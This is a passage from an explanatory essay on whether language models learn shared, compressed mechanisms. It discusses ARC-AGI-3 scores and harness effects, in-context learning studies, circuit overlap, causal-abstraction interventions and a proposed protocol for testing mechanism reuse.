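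The last column multiplies the five success rates, which gives the expected rate of passing all five tests if success on one were unrelated to success on another. The models did better than that. A shared representation would produce this pattern, because a model that had the right rule could use it on all five tests. But differences in difficulty would produce it too, since an easy puzzle is likely to be easy in all five forms. The results count against the view that a right answer normally comes with a fully reusable rule, but they don't show how often the models had one.

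Other changes affect only the wording of a problem. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that typing errors in questions lowered accuracy, while extra filler words mostly did not. With its reasoning mode on, GPT-5.4 lost 14.7 percentage points to keyboard errors, 1.6 times the loss with reasoning off. This shows that reasoning at length doesn't protect a model from superficial changes. It tells us less about compression, because a misspelled word reaches the model as different tokens, so the model could misread a quantity and still apply a general procedure to it.

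### Learning a game without instructions

All these tests give the whole problem at the start. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, instead consists of games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. At each turn, the player sees a 64 × 64 grid in up to 16 colours and chooses from at most seven kinds of action, such as pressing a key or selecting a cell, without being told what they do. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones, so a player who has understood the first levels has less to discover.

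*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the designers also used a test that closely resembles mechanism compression. They checked whether one program could solve two games while being at least 50 per cent shorter than two separate programs combined. If it could, the games were probably too similar. For two games that each take a 200-line program, the joint program would have to be 200 lines or shorter to meet that threshold. A joint program of 350 lines would mean that the games shared little. A model therefore can't do well across the collection by learning the rules of one game and adjusting them slightly. It needs a general way to learn games, or previous training on something similar.

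The score for each level compares the number of actions that the AI took, a, with a human baseline, h:

level score = (h / a)²

The baseline is roughly the median number of actions taken by people who completed the level on their first attempt. An AI that needs 100 actions where the baseline is 10 scores 1 per cent for that level, and one that needs 20 scores 25 per cent. The score for beating the baseline is capped, and later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the total and the last for 5/15. A player who matched the baseline on the first two levels and then got stuck would score 3/15, or 20 per cent.

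The foundation says that people can solve 100 per cent of the games. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept it if at least two of them finished, so an average person would not necessarily score 100. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published records that the average tester would have scored 48 per cent on the public games.

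When the benchmark came out, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest among the leading models, at 0.50 per cent. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16 per cent in July, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 per cent in September. Astra's score could mean that it solved every level with about 26 per cent more actions than the baseline, or that it played nearly two-thirds of the games perfectly and failed the others completely.

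These scores come from the foundation's standard harness, the software that passes information between the game and the model. It carries forward notes the model saves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also gives results for a "provider adapter", which preserves the model's private reasoning between turns and condenses long histories. The table shows Astra's scores and the cost of each run on the 55 semi-private games, which the foundation does not publish.

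| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort. It also corrects a widespread comparison of Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, because Sol's score came from the standard harness.

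OpenAI had already investigated Sol's low scores. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped its oldest moves as the history grew. The model had a record of recent moves and brief notes but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again at each turn. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and condensed the history, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent while producing a sixth as much output. OpenAI has an interest in a favourable test, but ARC Prize's own runs of Astra show the same effect.

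The standard score is fairer for comparing models across companies, but the adapter is arguably closer to how people play, since they don't forget their reasoning after each move. The gap between the two scores also matters for compression, because a player who had reduced a game to a few rules should lose little by having to write them down. Astra lost more than a third of its score, which suggests that its notes left out much of what it was using. The notes may have omitted unfinished plans and rejected guesses rather than the rules.

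### What a small number of actions shows

With the adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than AI systems even after the systems could finish the games. Instead, it found that leading models play about as efficiently as people once they have worked out how a game operates.

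This is the strongest behavioural evidence so far that a language model can learn unfamiliar rules from little experience. Blind trial and error within the game can't explain the result, because random play in development tests almost never completed any level beyond the introductory ones.

But *ARC-AGI-3* counts only moves in the game as actions, not the reasoning steps or attempts that a model makes internally. A system could write out every possible short program for the game, discard those that conflicted with what it had seen, and then choose the most informative next move. It might need very few actions but an enormous amount of computation. Action efficiency therefore measures how much a player learns from each observation, which is only part of what Krakauer and colleagues mean by doing "more with less".

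Astra's notes provide some direct evidence of a compact description. The model wrote them for its own later use, inventing a shorthand for each game that recorded where objects were, what each control did and which moves it planned. For example, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" described changes to two coloured mechanisms in the right order. A few such lines replace thousands of coloured cells, so the notes coarse-grain the game. ARC Prize doesn't report altering a note to test whether the model's next moves changed accordingly. We also can't infer from a compact note that the activations behind it are compact.

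In another set-up, Astra could write and run programs. In one maze game, it began with a program for finding routes, then added programs for combat and for guards on patrol. This is the kind of modification Krakauer and colleagues describe, at least within one game. But it built a new set of tools for each game. This may be because the designers succeeded in choosing games with little in common, so the tools don't show whether the model would reuse a solution when it could.

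It is also unclear how much the scores depend on earlier training. ARC Prize believes that training now covers ARC-AGI-1 and its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, so densely that models no longer need to adapt much. During one test, Gemini 3 referred to the puzzles' colours correctly even though the prompt contained only numbers and never mentioned ARC. High scores on those two tests, such as Claude Opus 5's 97.5 and 90.4 per cent, are therefore hard to interpret. The private ARC-AGI-3 games are deliberately different from the public ones, but a developer could still train a model on large numbers of similar games. Anthropic hasn't explained Opus 5's improvement, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* calls targeted data and reinforcement learning plausible reasons for it.

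Researchers also disagree about what the early low scores measured. With a harness designed around a few of the public games, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game and stayed at 0 on another. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that the model could see the grids well enough and that hand-built strategies don't transfer. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, not planning, determines performance. If so, some of the improvement since March may have come from reading the grids better.

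Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports criticism of the claim that Astra's result proves general intelligence, and ARC Prize doesn't make that claim. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of what people have to learn.

In *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026), Astra controlled simulated robots and had a higher average score than any of 40 publicly listed robot-control systems. It did about twice as well as the best of those systems on tasks that test generalization, and about half as well on tasks that need precision. It completed only 22.5 per cent of its attempts, but the best listed system completed 19.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 had completed under 1 per cent. We would expect a model with reusable representations to do well on tasks that test generalization, but a very large collection of learned routines could also produce this result.

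### The price of a solved task

At the end of 2025, ARC Prize listed Claude Opus 4.5 at 37.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, at a cost of $2.20 per task. A system that used Gemini 3 Pro with additional software scored 54 per cent at $30 per task. Dividing the cost per task by the success rate gives about $5.85 per solved task for the first system and $56 for the second. The second system solved about 44 per cent more tasks, but each solved task cost nearly ten times as much.

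Astra's best run on ARC-AGI-3 cost about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each they finished, so Astra cost roughly 20 times as much as a successful person. The testers' fee mostly pays for their time. The energy a brain uses on one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity. Astra's price also includes much more than electricity, so comparing it with either the fee or the brain's electricity cost doesn't cleanly measure how efficiently a person or a model solves a game.

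Cost is also a poor measure of compression. On the games Astra solved with both harnesses, the adapter cut the number of tokens by 49 per cent because the software no longer made the model repeat its own work. The model's parameters did not change, so its stored representations had not become more compact.

More reasoning didn't always cost more, either. With both the adapter and the standard harness, the run at maximum effort was the cheapest per task and the run without reasoning was the most expensive, probably because a model that thinks more before each move makes fewer wasted moves.

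### The price of training

Children learn a language from far less text than models do. The smallest of the three OLMo2 models was trained on 4 trillion tokens, or about 3 trillion words. A child hears fewer than 100 million words before the teenage years, so the model received at least 30,000 times as much language. Children also see and touch things and talk to people, which no text corpus provides, and they are born with brains shaped by evolution. But models learn facts about medicine, law and programming that children don't.

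The BabyLM Challenge, which Warstadt and colleagues first ran in 2023, helps separate how much text a model needs to learn a language from how much it needs to learn everything else. Entrants had to train a model on no more than 100 million words. The organisers reported that the winning entries outperformed models trained on trillions of words on the challenge's tests, which mainly covered grammar and language understanding. Attempts to imitate how children learn by presenting easier material first were mostly unsuccessful.

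A network evidently doesn't need trillions of words to learn much of English grammar. The winners improved on ordinary methods by changing the network's design and training, so the amount of data models usually need depends partly on how developers train them. Most of the additional text given to large models must serve other purposes, such as supplying facts and specialised skills. This looks like "more with more", though facts are hard for anyone to compress, because no general principle would let a person work out the capital of France.

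Krakauer and colleagues' definition depends more on how much further learning each new problem requires than on how much training came before. A network could see a million sums, form a representation of the carry, and then need only one example to add times in hours and minutes. On this point, it would do well by the definition despite its extensive training. The network trained on orbits does poorly, since it learned from 10 million sequences and still couldn't work out forces from a few further examples. To judge a model by this standard, we have to look at what it can learn from a prompt.

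### Learning from an instruction or a few examples

Krakauer and colleagues support their view of human intelligence with a study of the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory (Courellis and colleagues, 2024). They report that monkeys and people learned two sets of associations between arbitrary symbols. Each set belonged to its own context, which nobody identified for them. A subject who has grasped this structure and notices that one association has changed can infer that the others have changed too.

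After trial and error, the activity of many neurons formed a geometric arrangement that made this inference possible. A person could also form the same arrangement within minutes of hearing a verbal explanation, but a monkey could not. Krakauer and colleagues see this as understanding directly changing a neural network's structure, and say that nobody has demonstrated it in a language model.

Language models change their behaviour when given an instruction, even if it describes a newly invented rule. It is an open question whether the instruction creates a new internal arrangement that produces the new behaviour, as it seems to in the hippocampus, or selects a procedure the model had already learned in training.

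Park and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning of Representations*, showed that a model's representations can reorganise within a single prompt, without any change to its parameters. They assigned familiar words, such as "apple" and "bird", to points on a grid, with no relation between a word's usual meaning and its position. They gave the model long lists of words produced by moving at random between neighbouring points. As the list grew, the activations for the words shifted, rather suddenly, from an arrangement based on meaning to one that matched the grid.

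This flexibility was limited when the words were days of the week, which already have a strong order. The new arrangement appeared in the activations but did not displace the old one. The experiment also leaves some doubt about how the grid forms. A transformer's attention mixes information from nearby words, and neighbours on the grid repeatedly appear next to each other in the list. Mixing alone could draw their representations together, producing a map that the model had not inferred and might not use.

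The result nevertheless weakens one part of Krakauer and colleagues' contrast. A trained language model can acquire a new representational structure while processing a prompt, without the laborious training that monkeys need. But the model in Park and colleagues' experiment learned the structure from a long series of examples. The hippocampus study is striking because a short explanation had the same effect as the examples, and Park and colleagues' experiment didn't include one.

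*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* concludes, from prompts with one to ten examples, that additional examples strengthen a circuit the model already has. Its main tasks use simple patterns such as ABA, where the first item returns at the end, and ABB, where the second item repeats. The researchers swapped activations between prompts to find the attention heads responsible for three stages: turning the examples into abstract symbols, working out the next symbol, and retrieving the item it stands for.

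If this is right, a few examples are enough because the model learned the general procedure long before. Reusing a procedure takes little new learning, and it fits emergent intelligence better than building a new circuit for each pattern would. It would also mean that a model can learn from a prompt only by combining procedures it already has. People may face a similar limit, since a verbal explanation only works for someone who already understands the concepts in it. Webb and colleagues go further and suggest that in-context learning may itself depend on analogy, in which the model finds what the examples have in common and applies it to the new case.

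Krakauer and colleagues also cite research in which only people who could explain a task in words reached the correct solution. The models in *PotARCin* produced correct grids 10 to 21 percentage points more often than correct definitions, so they could often solve puzzles they could not explain.

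## Tests that could tell the two apart

A model that picks up a new task from a few examples may have adjusted a mechanism it uses for other tasks, or it may already have had a separate mechanism for something very similar. A model that mostly adjusts a few shared mechanisms comes close to doing "more with less", as Krakauer and colleagues require, while one with a separate mechanism for almost every task resembles Kilov's archipelago of experts. Both models could get the same test scores, but they would differ in how much new machinery each additional task requires.

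### The cost of one more task

Suppose a model performs k tasks, and we measure its mechanisms by the number of entries they need, as with the tables and rules for addition. If every task has its own mechanism of 200 entries, the total is

200k

If the tasks instead share a core of 500 entries, and each task needs 20 more entries to adapt the core, the total is

500 + 20k

| Number of tasks | Separate mechanisms | Shared core |
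| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 200 | 520 |
| 2 | 400 | 540 |
| 3 | 600 | 560 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 700 |
| 100 | 20,000 | 2,500 |

With two tasks, the separate mechanisms are smaller in total than the shared one, so the size of the mechanism for one task doesn't show whether it is shared. Researchers have to measure how the total size grows as they add tasks. In this example, one more task adds 200 entries without sharing and 20 with it.

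Real models could fall in between. If ten tasks belong to two families, each with its own core, the total is 2 × 500 + 10 × 20 = 1,200, and it rises by an extra 500 when the first task from the second family is added. Adding the tasks in several orders would reveal such jumps.

Some sharing is also trivial, because every task requires the model to read a prompt and produce an answer. Suppose 100 of the 200 entries in each separate mechanism do this work and are the same for all tasks. The total for k tasks is then 100 + 100k, which grows half as fast as 200k, even though the mechanisms share nothing specific to the problems. So we need to know what the shared part does as well as how large it is.

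### Circuits and their overlap

Nobody can directly count the entries in a large model's mechanisms. Researchers often study a circuit instead, a small set of components that is enough to explain the model's behaviour on one task. To find it, they replace one component's activations with those from a different prompt and measure how much the right answer's lead shrinks. They then work backwards, looking for the earlier components that most affect the ones they have found.

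*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compared the circuits for two tasks in GPT-2 Medium. In the names task, the model reads that Matthew and Robert were at school and that Robert gave a ring to someone, and must continue with "Matthew". In the colours task, it reads a list of three coloured objects and must give the colour of one of them.

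The model handles the two tasks in much the same way. Some attention heads detect the repeated word, which is "Robert" in the names task and the object's name in the colours task. Later heads copy a word from the prompt into the answer. In the names task, heads in between steer the copying away from the repeated name. In the colours task, different heads steer it towards the right colour.

Of the 32 heads that mattered most, 25 (78 per cent) belonged to both circuits, four only to the names circuit and three only to the colours circuit. With no overlap, the two circuits would have had 57 heads in total. Two random sets of the same sizes, drawn from GPT-2 Medium's 384 attention heads, would share about two. Circuits in the same model don't always overlap. In the smaller GPT-2, the names circuit shares essentially nothing with the circuit that other researchers found for a task about greater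 numbers.

These counts depend on a cut-off, since Merullo and colleagues kept the top 2 per cent of heads at each stage. They say they have no exact way to measure overlap. They traced only attention heads, so the circuits leave out the other layers. The same head could also do different jobs in the two tasks.

Their repair experiment is better evidence of a shared mechanism. GPT-2 Medium always named one of the three colours but chose the right one only 49.6 per cent of the time. The heads that steer copying in the names task were active here too, but their signal was noisy and slightly harmful. When the researchers adjusted four heads to act as they do in the names task, accuracy rose to 93.7 per cent, and the later heads changed as expected from the names circuit. The copying part of the circuit therefore seems to work for both tasks. But the researchers had to make the adjustment, whereas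 emergent intelligence would require the model to adapt the mechanism by itself.

Another way to test whether two tasks share components is to remove some of them. Removing the copying heads should harm both tasks, while removing the heads that only the colours task uses should harm only that task. Merullo and colleagues confirmed only that the colours task suffers in the second case. When they stopped those heads from reading the question, accuracy on colours fell to 35 per cent, about what guessing among three colours would give, compared with about 50 per cent when they did the same to random heads in those layers. A complete test would also measure how the same intervention affects the names task and an unrelated task of similar difficulty, because some components are necessary for almost anything a model does.

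In 2024, Nainani and colleagues varied the prompts for the names task and found that the model reused the circuit with some additional connections, according to *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026). The 2026 paper also reports partial reuse between a task written in symbols and a version in ordinary language. Both versions required a yes or no answer, so the shared heads might only have been preparing the answer.

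The synergy scores that Riedl and Rosas favour would not help here, because a table and a rule can have the same synergy.

### Swapping part of a sum

Overlap shows which components two tasks share, but not what those components compute. To find that out, researchers can make the same change to the network and to an algorithm, then compare the effects. If every change has the same effect on both, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning it describes the network's causes and effects at a coarser level.

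Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the method with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that it first computes x + y and then adds z. The test has five steps:

1. Write the hypothesis as an algorithm with an intermediate variable, S = x + y, and the output S + z.
2. Choose a location in the network that might hold S.
3. Run the network on 4, 5 and 6, and save the activations at that location. In the algorithm, S is now 9.
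4. Run the network on 1, 2 and 3, which would normally give 6, but insert the saved activations before the later layers finish.
5. Compare the answers. Changing S to 9 in the algorithm gives 9 + 3 = 12, so the network should also answer 12.

This swap is an interchange intervention. If primes mark the numbers in the run that supplied the activations, the network's answer after the swap should be

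x′ + y′ + z

for every pair of inputs. Networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers usually report the percentage of swaps that give the predicted answer.

The numbers need some care. In this example, the network would also answer 12 if the location held y + z (1 + 11) or x + z (2 + 10), because each saved number is exactly three more than the one it replaces. Taking the activations from 2, 4 and 7 instead gives a different answer for each possibility:

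| What the location holds | Answer after a swap from 4, 5, 6 | Answer after a swap from 2, 4, 7 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing that the network uses | 6 | 6 |
| x | 9 | 7 |
| y | 9 | 8 |
| z | 9 | 10 |
| x + y | 12 | 9 |
| x + z | 12 | 11 |
| y + z | 12 | 12 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 13 |

Geiger and colleagues also applied the method to networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. A BERT-based network with 88 per cent accuracy partly matched an algorithm that compares the sentences phrase by phrase. A simpler network with 46 per cent accuracy showed no such match.

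Partial matches are common and hard to interpret. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 Small to add three numbers, x, y and z, each from 1 to 10, without errors. Its early layers held the three numbers separately, and by the last layer only their sum remained. In the layers between, each hypothesis about a partial sum gave the right prediction for only some of the swaps. The partial sum x + y matched the most swaps, probably because the model processes text from left to right and has no access to z when it processes y.

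The hypothesis that a location holds the complete sum passed every swap in every layer, but this success is trivial because the hypothesis describes the network only as a black box that turns three numbers into their total. Pîslar and colleagues therefore measure how many inputs a more informative hypothesis can explain at a given accuracy. They also combine hypotheses, to allow for a network that uses different procedures for different inputs. On a true-or-false logic task, no single procedure matched the network perfectly on more than half of the inputs, but a combination did so on 75 per cent.

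Combining procedures makes the description more accurate but longer, and so less compressed. Suppose we assign 1,000 sums to four procedures. If a rule such as "x is at most 3" decides which procedure applies, the assignment takes only a few extra bits. If there is no pattern, it takes two bits per sum, or 2,000 bits, and the description starts to resemble a bag of heuristics.

### When the mapping does the computing

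A network rarely stores a variable such as x + y in just a few neurons. Researchers therefore train a mapping that expresses the activations in new coordinates, swap one or more of those coordinates, and convert the result back. They adjust the mapping until the swaps produce the answers the algorithm predicts. With a very flexible mapping, this procedure can succeed no matter what the network is doing.

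*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network that solves a task can be matched to any algorithm for that task if the mapping between them is flexible enough. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations and that, for each possible answer, every layer has some pattern of activations that can produce it. The mapping can then identify the input from the activations, calculate the algorithm's variables itself, and choose new activations that lead to the required answer.

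The problem also occurs in practice. The researchers tested small language models on the names task against an algorithm whose one variable records the order in which the names appear. With a flexible mapping, the algorithm perfectly matched even untrained models, whose parameters were still random. It also matched two trained models that couldn't do the task. None of these models could have been using the algorithm, so the matches must have come from the mapping.

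*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) connects this result to an older worry in philosophy that, under a loose definition of computation, almost any physical system carries out almost any computation. The new proof suggests that the problem remains even if the definition requires the right causes and effects, which philosophers had hoped would solve it. The paper considers further limits on which parts of a system may stand for a variable.

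### Limiting and checking the mapping

The simplest limit is to allow only rotations of the activations, or other linear mappings, which can't do much computation themselves. In the largest model that Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested, linear mappings became more successful during training, roughly in step with the model's ability, while the most flexible mapping was nearly perfect from the beginning. But some networks represent variables nonlinearly, and a linear mapping will miss those variables.

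Linear mappings can mislead too. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) looked for a representation of the carry in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model that gets over 99 per cent of two-digit sums right. They didn't find one with rotations alone, but a slightly more flexible linear mapping seemed to succeed. They used it to replace the carry in 27 + 64 with "no carry" from 18 + 11, which should change the answer from 91 to 81. Swaps like this one worked well.

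Further analysis suggested that the model doesn't add with this variable. One direction in the activations separated sums with a carry from sums without one. Another, at right angles to it, raised or lowered the answer by ten. The mapping had linked the two, so a difference in the carry moved the activations along the direction that changes the answer. When the researchers deleted both directions, accuracy fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. This is strong evidence but not proof, because models can compensate for damage.

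The same method made Pythia-1B, another open model, appear to follow an absurd grammar rule in which "man" takes "is" and "woman" takes "are". The geometry looked different for the real rule, in which singular subjects take singular verbs and plural subjects take plural verbs. Activations for sentences with plural subjects were already in the region that produces plural verbs before any editing. Checking for this helps distinguish a variable the model uses from one the mapping has assembled.

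Changing 734 to 634 by swapping a carry is therefore weaker evidence if researchers trained their mapping to produce exactly such changes. This objection applies less to the Othello experiments, because Li and colleagues trained their probes to read the board, not to produce the new legal moves.

Control tasks, which Hewitt and Liang introduced for probes in 2019 and other researchers have since applied to interventions, provide another check. To test a supposed carry, we could give each of the 100 pairs of units digits a random label and train a mapping to make the network behave as if that label determined the carry. If swaps succeed 97 per cent of the time for the real carry, that is very weak evidence that the network represents it if they also succeed 95 per cent of the time for the random labels, but much stronger evidence if they succeed only 55 per cent of the time. Untrained networks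 can serve as a control in the same way.

Description-length scoring, which Voita and Titov proposed for probes in 2020, charges for the mapping's complexity as well as its errors:

total bits = bits to describe the mapping + bits to correct its mistakes

Suppose we want to record whether each of 10,000 sums has a carry. Listing the answers takes about 10,000 bits. A simple mapping that takes 1,000 bits to describe and is right 98 per cent of the time needs about 1,400 more bits for corrections, for a total of about 2,400. A flexible mapping that makes no mistakes but takes 50,000 bits to describe uses more bits than the list.

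This kind of score is particularly useful for testing whether tasks share a mechanism. If one mapping works for ten tasks, we count its bits once, whereas ten separate variables need ten mappings, and we count the bits for each. The score depends on how we describe mappings, so it is safer to compare scores within one scheme than to treat the number of bits as a fact about the network.

Testing the mapping on held-out problems is probably the most important check. The proof guarantees that a mapping exists, but not that it will work on new inputs. In the names task, the mapping failed on sentences with names it had not been trained on. The held-out problems should come from a different domain, because the misleading carry in Llama also worked on held-out sums of the same type.

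### A combined protocol

These methods would be more informative if applied together to a family of problems that share one known structure, such as adding amounts in two units, like feet and inches. If m small units make one large unit, the rule is to add the small units and, if the total reaches m, subtract m and carry 1. Only m changes between feet and inches (12), hours and minutes (60), pounds and ounces (16), and weeks and days (7).

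1. **Measure growth.** Find a circuit for each domain at the same level of accuracy, and record how the combined size grows as domains are added in different orders. Include a task that uses the same format but needs no carry, such as repeating the larger amount, to identify the components that only read the question or write the answer.
2. **Predict the variable.** Write down in advance that the shared variable is whether the small units reach m. Train one restricted mapping to find it, using only lengths and times, and compare its success with control tasks.
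3. **Intervene.** Normally, 3 ft 8 in + 2 ft 7 in = 6 ft 3 in. Replace the carry with "no carry" from another sum in feet and inches, then with "no carry" from a sum in hours and minutes. Both swaps should change the answer to 5 ft 3 in.
4. **Test an unseen domain.** Use the same mapping, without retraining it, on weights. The answer to 2 lb 9 oz + 1 lb 10 oz should change from 4 lb 3 oz to 3 lb 3 oz. Then repeat the test with invented units.
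5. **Change one rule.** Tell the model that a foot now has 9 inches, and count the examples it needs to reach a fixed accuracy. Compare this with the number it needs for an unrelated rule of similar length. Then repeat the swap. The first sum should now give 6 ft 6 in normally and 5 ft 6 in without the carry.

The predictions in step 3 assume that the carry affects only the larger unit. If the same variable also triggers the subtraction of 12, the answer after the swap should be 5 ft 15 in. Researchers should choose between these two predictions before seeing the results, since accepting either answer would make the test easier to pass.

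| Step | Separate mechanisms predict | A shared mechanism predicts | Evidence against separate mechanisms | Evidence against a shared mechanism |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Growth | Each domain adds about as much as the last | Later domains add little | Growth levels off, even without the parts that read and answer | Growth stays steady through the last domain |
| Variable | Each domain needs its own mapping | One mapping fits lengths and times | One mapping does well on both and badly on control tasks | Separate mappings do far better than one |
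| Intervention | Swaps work only within a domain | Swaps also work between domains | A carry from times gives the predicted length | Swaps work within each domain but not between them |
| Unseen domain | The mapping fails without retraining | The mapping works unchanged | Correct predictions for weights and invented units | Success on lengths and times only |
| Rule change | Costs about as much as an unrelated rule | Takes few examples and keeps the same variable | Quick learning, after which the old swap still works | Slow learning, or quick learning with a different variable |

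A model that fails the third step might still share a variable other than the one the researchers predicted. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, adds without an explicit carry, and it could do something similar with inches. Swaps would then fail even within one domain, which would show that the researchers had predicted the wrong variable. The growth measurement helps here because it doesn't assume any particular variable.

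Success at the fifth step is also ambiguous by itself, since the model may have learned many number systems separately. The protocol therefore repeats the swap after the rule change. A strong model may need no examples. Researchers would then have to use a less familiar change or measure how much further training it takes.

Researchers have already carried out parts of the protocol. Lindsey and colleagues changed the year in a journal citation by replacing a feature used for addition, and Gurnee and colleagues changed the answers to several questions by swapping one country for another. Both results favour shared mechanisms, but neither group measured how the size of the mechanisms grew with the number of tasks, or how much training the model needed to learn a changed rule.

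### What stands in the way

The first four steps require access to a model's activations. The developers of most leading models don't release the parameters, so only their own staff and chosen partners can do them. Outside researchers can still test behaviour, for example by counting the actions a model takes on ARC-AGI-3 or checking whether it treats two histories alike when they lead to the same state. Such tests can show that a model learns quickly or behaves consistently, but not that two tasks share a variable inside it.

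Open models allow the full protocol, but a result for one may not hold for another. Even small networks with perfect scores on modular addition used different procedures. Models that reason in writing are also harder to test, because they may write the carry into the text and read it back later. Researchers could forbid written steps to test the network alone, or edit the written carry as well to test the whole system.

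The fourth and fifth steps are weaker tests when the model's training data is unknown. The mapping was not fitted on pounds and ounces, but the model was certainly trained on text that includes them, probably with thousands of such sums. Using units invented at random for the test avoids exact repetition, but the model may still have trained on very similar problems. Where developers publish the training text, researchers can search it for close matches and compare the model's performance with and without them.

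Attribution graphs and circuits also leave much of each model unexplained. If the missing parts are the same for every task, they don't affect the growth measurement much. But suppose the measured total for k tasks is 500 + 20k entries, and each task also has a memorized shortcut of 100 entries that the tool doesn't detect. The true total is then 500 + 120k. For ten tasks, the researchers would report 700 entries when the model uses 1,700. The true figure is much closer to the 2,000 expected if the tasks shared nothing.
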